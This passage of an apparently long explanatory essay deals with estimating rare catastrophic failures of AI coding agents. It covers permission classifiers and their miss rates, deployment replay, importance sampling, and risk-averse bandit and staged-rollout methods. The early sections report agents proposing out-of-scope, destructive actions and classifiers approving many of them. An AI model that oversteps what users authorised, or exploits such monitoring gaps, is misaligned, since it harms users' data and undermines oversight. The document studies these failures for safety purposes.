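A classifier's miss rate depends heavily on which dangerous actions it has to judge. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 9 of them (17%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%). The sample is small because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to notice and label it, so cases that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune part of the classifier, so the measured miss rate may be slightly too low.

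The same report includes 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, of which the classifier missed 5.7%. The interval for this miss rate is much narrower, at about 4% to 7%, but synthetic leaks may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes in real work.

Independent researchers found a far higher miss rate on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, and worded most of them to leave some doubt about which items the user meant. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended items (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side.

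In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test a newer version in November. The classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that Claude Code proposed. When they resubmitted the identical actions, it approved 10 in one repeat and 16 in another. When they added a statement of what the user had authorised, it approved 8%.

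Many of these misses result from a lack of information more than from bad judgement. Across Claude Code and two other coding agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Clear instructions can therefore lower d as well as m.

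| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Stated scope (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 8% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
| Original requests (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
| Original requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

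To get an overall miss rate, a company has to weight each of these rates by how often its conditions occur. If 90% of dangerous attempts resembled the clear commands and 10% resembled the tasks set by Ji and colleagues, the classifier would miss 18% overall. If the split were even, it would miss 46%.

These results don't show that people would do better, because neither paper tested whether ordinary users would approve the same actions. A person who isn't told which jobs are off limits could make the same mistake.

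### What an A/B test would have shown

In the confirmation example, asking is the safer arm, but for typical users of Claude Code, the evidence suggests that asking carries more risk of severe failure than auto mode does. An ordinary A/B test would not have revealed this, because detecting the difference at the failure rates calculated above would have taken about 670,000 users per arm.

The test would probably still have favoured auto mode, because it saves people from constant interruptions. But the same test would probably have favoured removing every check at least as strongly, since the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions (0.4% of them in March). A test of everyday value would hardly have distinguished the two, even though an agent with no check would have let through all 1,053 of the testers' dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116.

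### Synthetic cases in Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor built a similar system, Auto-review, and made it the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how they tested its classifier. They took about 12 hours of sessions by Cursor's own developers and removed repeated actions, which left 6,122 labelled examples. They used these to check whether the classifier would interfere with normal work. The worst cases were too rare in normal use, so the team generated more examples in which an agent might read secrets, touch production data or follow untrusted instructions.

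They also ran the same case several times. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear. This check takes little effort, but a company could easily skip it by testing each case only once.

Removing repeated actions makes sense for testing a classifier, but it also removes information about how often each action occurs. The synthetic cases have no natural frequency. The examples can therefore help estimate m, but not d.

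Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. A classifier that blocked nothing would score better on both measures, so these measures are useful only alongside results on dangerous cases.

### Estimating how often danger arises

A company can try to estimate d by replaying past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes identifying information and replaces the old model's last answer with one from the new model. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the company can use the share of bad answers to forecast how common they will be after release.

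The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is good enough for many purposes, but some were much worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports one behaviour that was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 per 100,000 answers instead of 1.7. The paper attributes most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers could probably reduce.

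The bigger problem for severe failures is that OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each user in the confirmation example sent 100 messages in two weeks, the agent would attempt a catastrophic action about once in 5 million messages, 25 times rarer than that limit. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including that failure.

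Replays are more useful for counting dangerous conditions, which are more common than dangerous attempts. For example, a company could count how often an agent has access to a live database while working on a vague request. It could then simulate that situation thousands of times and measure how often the agent attempts something destructive. This splits d into two rates that are easier to measure, although their errors multiply.

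Replaying an agent's work safely is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's tools change things. OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a model judging whether sessions were simulated or real did no better than chance. However, past sessions may be a poor guide once a company removes approval prompts, since people may then give the agent different work.

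### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

If a test contains no failures, an analyst can still look at how close the model came to failing. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. Most requests in a test may have a probability near zero, but a larger set will usually include some that are more likely to produce the behaviour.

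Their method uses the ten requests with the highest probabilities in the test. Let p be the highest probability expected among n requests. They assume that −ln(p) follows a power law in n, fit the law to the ten requests, and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the highest expected probability, p, is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000. The tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln(p) by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest probability will be about 0.56% among 10,000 requests and 2.1% among 100,000.

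Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For harmful chemical and biological instructions, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for events that may never have occurred in the test, but accuracy within a factor of ten wouldn't settle the confirmation example, where halving the estimated loss would change the decision.

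The method assumes that requests after launch come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the ten highest probabilities already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues tested it on sets of requests up to a thousand times as large as the original, but a popular assistant may receive billions. For harmful actions, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about what it would do, and it may behave differently with real tools.

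*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources on prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to precisely estimate the probability of one particular rare event. It treats the method from Jones and colleagues as better suited to predicting when failures will start to appear at scale.

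### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common by an amount that the analyst can calculate, so the conversion back to the original rate doesn't depend on a guess. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create a deliberately less safe version of a model and collect its answers to a request. They give each answer x the weight

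w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that answer and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. To estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers, they add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 250 harmful ones, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimated rate for the original model is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

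In their experiments, this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed why trying each request only once can mislead. On one try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given a harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every answer the original model can, because the estimate leaves out any failure that the unsafe version never produces. The analyst also needs the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which outside testers usually lack for commercial models. Another AI model judges which answers are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate.

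Each estimate applies to one request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a company still needs to know how often people use each wording. Importance sampling can estimate how likely a rare answer is, but not how often dangerous conditions occur.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

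Angell and colleagues tested their method on single answers from models that don't reason at length before responding. To apply it to an agent, an analyst would also have to model how users and software respond to each step. The method would multiply the weights for all the steps, so modest differences between the original agent and its unsafe version can make the estimate very noisy after dozens of steps.

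## Decision rules and bandit algorithms that give weight to catastrophes

Deliberate tests can show a company roughly how often an agent will cause a severe failure, but the company still has to decide how much everyday convenience would justify that risk. The usual rule is to compare average outcomes. Other rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and researchers have built several of them into bandit algorithms, which automatically choose which version of a product each user gets.

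### Four objectives

Let X be the value that a user gets from a version of the assistant, which is negative if the user loses money. A company could choose the version that does best on any of these objectives:

- **Mean:** E[X], the average value.
- **Mean minus a multiple of variance:** E[X] − λ × Var(X), where a larger λ means more aversion to risk.
- **CVaR (conditional value at risk):** the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases.
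- **Hard limit:** the highest E[X] among versions for which P(X < −ℓ) ≤ ε, meaning that the chance of losing more than ℓ is at most ε.

As a formula, CVaR is the largest value, over all x, of

x − E[max(x − X, 0)] / α

For a continuous distribution, the best x is the value that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. The formula then subtracts the average shortfall below x within that fraction.

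In the confirmation example, the worst 1% of users in the ask arm would lose about $53 on average even without severe failures. Severe failures happen to one in a thousand of these users, which adds about $200 to the group's average loss. In the act arm, severe failures happen to two in a thousand of the worst 1% and add about $400.

The table uses a λ of 0.00001 and a hard limit under which at most 1.5 users per 100,000 may lose more than $10,000. The last column shows which version would be better if each severe failure cost $50,000 instead of $200,000.

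| Objective | Ask arm | Act arm | Better version at $50,000 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −$2 | −$3 | Act |
| Mean minus λ × variance | −6 | −11 | Act |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −$253 | −$452 | Ask |
| Hard limit | Passes | Fails | Ask |

At $200,000 per failure, asking is better under every objective. At $50,000, the average user is better off with the act version, but it is still unacceptable under CVaR and the hard limit.

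These figures assume that the company knows the failure rates. With 50,000 users per arm, the worst 1% of each arm is 500 people, and the act arm has one severe failure on average. Each failure moves the estimated CVaR by about $400. In about half of these tests, the act arm would have no more failures than the ask arm and would look better on CVaR too.

### How an ordinary bandit works

An A/B test usually assigns a fixed share of users to each version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm changes the shares as results arrive. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the problem resembles that of a gambler who wants to find the machine that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others.

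One common bandit algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each version a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as more users try the version. The next user gets the version with the highest score, so the algorithm picks versions that have done well so far or that few users have tried.

Researchers judge bandits by their regret, which is the reward lost by not always choosing the best version:

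regret = Σ Δᵢ × Nᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the best version's mean and version i's mean, and Nᵢ is the number of users who got version i. In the confirmation example, each user on the act version adds $1 of regret, so an A/B test that splits a million users evenly has a regret of $500,000. A good bandit's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

That result is excellent if the rewards are complete. If they record only everyday value, the act version looks $1 better, and the bandit will move nearly everyone to it. With ten million users, this shift would add almost $10 million of true regret every two weeks.

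### Penalising variance

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced the average reward with a combination of mean and variance. Their first algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For each version, calculate the variance of its rewards so far minus ρ times their average, where a larger ρ means more tolerance of risk.
2. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty, (5 + ρ)√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of users who have had that version and δ sets the level of confidence.
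3. Give the next user the version with the lowest result, and record the reward.

This ranks versions the same way as the second objective in the table, with λ equal to 1/ρ. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) explains that the formula can be read as a softened version of the constrained problem of maximizing return at a given level of risk.

Sani and colleagues define regret per user. For this algorithm, it shrinks towards zero when one version is clearly better. However, if two versions tie on the combined measure but have different means, the algorithm keeps switching between them. This makes rewards more variable, so the regret may never shrink to zero.

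Their second algorithm avoids this by trying all K versions equally often and then committing to the best one. Over n users, its expected regret is at most 2K/n^(1/3). With two versions and a million users, it would try each version on about 1,700 people. In the confirmation example, there is about a 95% chance that neither group would have a severe failure, so the algorithm would usually commit to a version before any severe failure had occurred.

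The guarantee would still hold, but it applies to rewards between 0 and 1, so the company would have to divide every amount by about $200,000 to fit a $200,000 loss into that range. On that scale, the variances of the two versions differ by only 0.00001, while the guarantee allows a regret of 0.04. If the company judged by variance alone, choosing either version would satisfy the guarantee.

Variance is also a strange measure of danger because it counts large gains as well as large losses. An assistant that saved one user in 100,000 from a $200,000 fraud would add as much variance as one that lost a user the same amount. The penalty can even lead someone to reject a gamble that can't lose money. A 1% chance of winning $100 has a mean of $1 and a variance of 99, so anyone with a λ of 0.02 would turn it down. Sani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest CVaR as an alternative.

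### Bandits that maximise CVaR

CVaR measures only bad outcomes, so it doesn't penalise unusually good ones. In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) developed bandit algorithms that use CVaR and tested them in a farming simulator, where they recommend planting dates for maize. A farmer who can't survive a failed harvest may prefer a date with a lower average yield but fewer terrible years.

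Their algorithm for continuous rewards works as follows:

1. Start each option's history with one imaginary reward, the highest that the option could produce.
2. Before each choice, give the rewards in each history random weights that add up to 1.
3. Calculate the CVaR of each reweighted history.
4. Choose the option with the highest CVaR, and add the reward it produces to its history.

Random weights change the result a lot when an option has little data, so the algorithm sometimes tries unfamiliar options. As data accumulate, the results vary less and the algorithm mostly chooses the best option. Baudry and colleagues prove that its CVaR regret eventually grows as slowly as any consistently good algorithm's can, provided rewards lie between zero and a known maximum. Earlier UCB methods also had logarithmic regret, but their bounds grow with 1/α², which is 10,000 when CVaR covers the worst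 1% of outcomes.

The algorithm adds an imaginary best outcome to each history but no imaginary worst one. If an agent has never deleted a database, reweighting its history cannot produce that loss. Although the algorithm is designed to avoid bad outcomes, it would therefore initially rate an untried, dangerous version too highly.

Their second algorithm comes closer to what an AI company needs. It requires a complete list of possible rewards and starts as if each one had happened once. Suppose the list includes a $200,000 loss, and 50,000 people have used the act version without a severe failure. The algorithm would then put the act version's average failure rate at about 2 per 100,000. If data from many millions of users had established the ask version's rate as 1 per 100,000, the next user would have about a 39% chance of getting the act version.

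That is much more cautious than assuming a rate of zero, but the caution comes from the imaginary failure at the start. The company also has to know which catastrophes to list.

Other algorithms assume a particular distribution. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) adds a limit on risk and proves its guarantees for rewards that follow a bell curve. Severe failures don't fit that assumption, because a $200,000 loss would be 10,000 standard deviations from the mean on a bell curve with the ordinary standard deviation of $20.

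### Heavy-tailed rewards and heavy-tailed regret

Some bandits are designed for rewards with extreme values, but many of them protect the estimated average by removing those values. A common method ignores the reward from the t-th user if its size is above

√(u × t / ln(1/δ))

where u is an upper limit on the average squared reward and δ is the acceptable chance of error. Unlike an ordinary cap, this threshold rises as data accumulate, so the estimate eventually approaches the true mean.

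In the confirmation example, u for the act version would be about 800,000. With δ at 1%, the method would ignore any $200,000 loss among about the first 230,000 users, who together would have four or five severe failures on average. If the company set u to about 400, based on uneventful data, the method would ignore such losses until about 460 million people had used the version.

A bandit can also have a heavy tail in its regret. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms tuned to make average regret as low as possible. For many common kinds of reward, they prove that over a wide range of x,

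P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

where the approximation holds on a logarithmic scale. A regret ten times as large is therefore only about ten times less likely. The average stays low because most runs go well, but the few bad runs can go very badly.

The most likely cause is bad luck at the start. If the best option gives poor early results, the algorithm stops choosing it and collects little of the data that would correct the mistake. For example, there is about a 10% chance that one of the first 10,000 users on the ask version has a severe failure, which would lower that version's average by $20. The act version's true average is only −$3, so the algorithm may keep choosing the act version for a very long time, even after that version has caused failures of its own.

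More exploration makes such runs rarer. Fan and Glynn show that doubling the amount of exploration changes the tail of the regret distribution from roughly 1/x to 1/x² or lighter, but raises average regret. They also show that regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of users if the best option's rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes. An algorithm tuned on everyday value would underestimate this variance, because severe failures multiply it by about a thousand.

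The 1/x result doesn't apply to every kind of reward. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, show that the condition it depends on fails for some broad classes of rewards, including those known only to lie within fixed limits. The regret tail can be lighter for these classes.

### Keeping close to the old version's reward

Managers often worry less about long-run regret than about losing too much while they experiment. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to improve its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Their rule requires that after every round t,

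total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

where μ₀ is the old version's mean reward and α is the fraction the company can afford to lose. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps:

1. Use ordinary UCB to pick the version it would try next.
2. Add up cautious estimates of the rewards from all choices so far, including this one.
3. Subtract the required total, (1 − α) × t × μ₀.
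4. If the result is zero or more, use the version that UCB picked. Otherwise, use the old version.

Each use of the old version adds α × μ₀ to a budget for experiments. If α is 10% and a new version might be worth nothing, one trial uses up what nine users on the old version add to the budget. The algorithm therefore starts by trying new versions on about one user in ten, and tries them more often if they do well.

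The probability that the limit holds in every round can be chosen, for example 95%. The limit adds regret that grows with 1/α, so a stricter limit adds more. The proof assumes that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise around them has tails no heavier than a bell curve's.

The guarantee protects the total of the mean rewards, not individual users. Suppose that, after subtracting severe losses, the ask version is worth $18 per user and the act version $17. A 10% limit allows a fall of $1.80 per user, so the algorithm could give everyone the act version forever without breaking the limit. Ten million users would then have 100 additional severe failures every two weeks. The algorithm is separately designed to find the better version, but the safety constraint would not prevent those failures.

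Later work makes the constraint stricter. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the algorithm actually receives, so a single $200,000 loss would use up the allowance from about 111,000 users. But the paper assumes that the old version always earns the same known reward, which isn't true of an assistant that sometimes causes severe failures itself. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to reach the fixed fraction of the old version's reward, so an algorithm can't build up an allowance and use it on one very bad experiment. That constraint still applies to expected reward, so a choice can satisfy it and end in a catastrophe.

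### Safety budgets and staged rollouts

A company can also fix the total amount it is willing to lose in a test. *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget* (Si, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) studies an experiment that compares several new versions and stops as soon as their total reward falls C dollars below what the old version would have earned. The paper cites Facebook's October 2021 outage as motivation.

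When the experiment stops, the company picks the new version with the highest average. It can pick wrongly because the safety budget ran out early or because a full-length test gave a misleading result. Si and colleagues calculate how to divide users among the versions to make a wrong choice least likely. When all versions are equally variable, this division gives the best version at least as large a share of users with a safety budget as without one. The company doesn't know beforehand which version is best, so the result is more useful as a guide to design than as an exact procedure. Si and colleagues also assume that rewards follow a bell curve, the old version's average is known, the shares stay fixed during the test, the budget is large, and the test is long.

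The budget works well when each loss is small, because the test can stop close to the limit, but it works badly when a single loss can exceed the whole budget. With a budget of $100,000, an early severe failure in the confirmation example would stop the test after a loss of about $200,000. If a failure cost $20 million, the test would stop only after a loss of 200 times the budget.

Limiting the number of people exposed to a new version reduces the potential harm even before anything has gone wrong. In a staged rollout, a company gives the version to a small share of users and raises the share if the results are good. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) automates this by choosing a share at each stage that is unlikely to exhaust a fixed budget. In simulations, saving some of the budget for later led to a faster rollout when a version did badly at first and then improved. A schedule that LinkedIn's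 data scientists had chosen without a specific budget was roughly consistent with this approach.

The rule of three gives a simple rollout schedule for limiting severe failures. If n people have used a version without a severe failure, exposing another n people could plausibly cause about three. A company that doubles the total number of users at each stage keeps that number constant. Going from 1,000 users to ten million would take about 13 doublings, or half a year at two weeks each. This schedule would still miss failures that take months to surface.

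The company also needs a sensible rule for what to do after a severe failure. The act version would cause its first severe failure after 50,000 users on average, and the ask version after 100,000. If the company cancelled any version after one such failure, it would almost certainly cancel both before reaching ten million users.

A cap on users limits the total loss only if there is also a limit on how much each user can lose. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) considers a platform that pays incentives in some taxi zones, and maximises the gain while limiting both the harm to a guardrail metric and the number of zones. Every chosen zone gets the same incentive, so limiting the number of zones also limits the total payment. When an agent has access to a production database, the loss per user has no such natural limit. For purchases, a company could create one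 by letting the agent spend at most $500 per user without approval over the whole test. Then 10,000 users could lose at most $5 million through unapproved purchases.

Automatic allocation can keep exposing people to the worse version. *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure* (2026) shows that a fixed, smooth randomised rule always assigns some share of users to the worse version. If that share is 1%, 100,000 of ten million users get it. The total number exposed stays bounded only if the probability of assigning the worse version falls to zero quickly enough as evidence builds.

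### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

All these algorithms learn by trying actions, which is dangerous when a command might delete the backups. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead let an agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of completing the whole task without a catastrophe.

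They first prove that asking for help is not enough in general to avoid catastrophe. Their construction has many kinds of situation, and learning the safe action in one gives no information about the others. An agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of cases has to guess in most kinds of situation, and over a long enough period it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, and if actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones. Their algorithm then works like this:

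1. Keep a set of candidate policies, each with a weight.
2. Occasionally ask the mentor at random, and reduce the weight of policies that would have acted differently.
3. At other times, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see what action it recommends.
4. Look for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask.

As the number of steps grows, the agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor and asks for help in a shrinking share of cases. The agent never has to observe a catastrophe, because the mentor supplies the knowledge it lacks.

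*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that also has to earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. In its example, the agent chooses between two untried actions, one of which leads to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell". Without help or prior knowledge, no algorithm can tell which is which.

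Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to measure how similar two situations are, and the number of questions per step falls very slowly as the number of steps grows. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound for a million steps is about 530,000 questions, before constant factors. They suggest that starting with a set of past examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

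The mentor also has to be safe. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so an agent that learned to match them would be unsafe. The mentor in these papers demonstrates an action instead of approving one. Demonstrating might encourage more thought, but it would also take more of the user's time.

The general idea is still promising, because an agent that asks selectively can keep most of the convenience. Suppose a third version of the assistant asks before 10% of its actions and keeps 90 cents of the $1 gain. If those questions prevent 90% of the severe failures that asking every time would prevent, the remaining extra failures cost 20 cents per user. The third version is then 70 cents per user better than always asking, and it would still be better as long as its questions prevented more than 55% of those failures.

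### Bringing in catastrophes that the data lack

Changing the objective doesn't supply missing data. Most tests with 10,000 users per arm contain no severe failures. Their data look the same as they would if the act version were perfectly safe, so any rule that uses only those data must make the same decision as it would for a perfectly safe version. On average, the act version will look $1 better in these tests by both the mean and CVaR.

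A prior can account for failures missing from the test data, and the choice of objective can then change the decision. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the expected extra loss after an uneventful test was 76 cents per user, so a company that cares about the mean would launch. For the worst 1% of users, the expected extra loss is about $76 each, so a company that maximises CVaR would keep asking.

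Making actions reversible helps even if nobody knows the failure rate. Suppose the company holds deleted files for a few days, which reduces the cost of 80% of severe failures from $200,000 to $1,000. The average failure then costs $40,800, and the extra failures in the act arm cost 41 cents per user instead of $2. Acting becomes 59 cents per user better than asking. But this wouldn't work for leaks, because a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the confidential file.

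A $200,000 loss may ruin one person, but insurance can spread it across many users. An insurer covering ten million users of the act version would expect about 200 severe failures every two weeks, typically give or take 14. The losses would total a fairly predictable $40 million or so, which the insurer could cover by charging each user about $4 plus its own costs. If insurance fully compensates the victims, there is much less reason to go beyond comparing averages. Insurance works this way only if failures are mostly independent. If one faulty update made thousands of agents delete files on the same day, the insurer could be ruined too.

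### What strong caution costs

The main objection to these rules is that they can sacrifice far too much everyday value. If the company in the confirmation example maximised CVaR for the worst 1%, it would keep asking for approval until acting was worth about $200 more per user in everyday value. Across 100,000 users, it would give up as much as $20 million to prevent one $200,000 loss. This trade is very hard to justify if $200,000 already includes everything the victim loses. If the true harm is larger, it would be clearer to use a larger figure than to hide the difference in the choice of α.

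If a severe failure cost only $50,000, a company that had ten million users and chose by CVaR would give up $5 million of net benefit every two weeks.

Strict limits also slow learning. Wu and colleagues point out that a company must explore to improve but cannot explore because it might lose too much. Under their rule, reducing α from 10% to 1% cuts the initial share of users who try a new version from about one in ten to one in a hundred.

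That delay can be dangerous if the old version causes more severe failures than the new one, but conservative bandits treat the old version as always safe to use. For typical users of Claude Code, evidence suggests that the old approval prompts were the riskier choice. If the failure rates in the confirmation example were reversed, every two weeks of delay would cost ten million users a total of $30 million, mostly from severe failures that the new version would have prevented.

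CVaR counts both versions' failures, so it doesn't favour the old version in this way. The bias comes from treating the old version's risk as known or acceptable while assuming the worst about the new one. A company can avoid this by estimating severe failures for both versions with equal care, including those that happen after a user clicks "approve".
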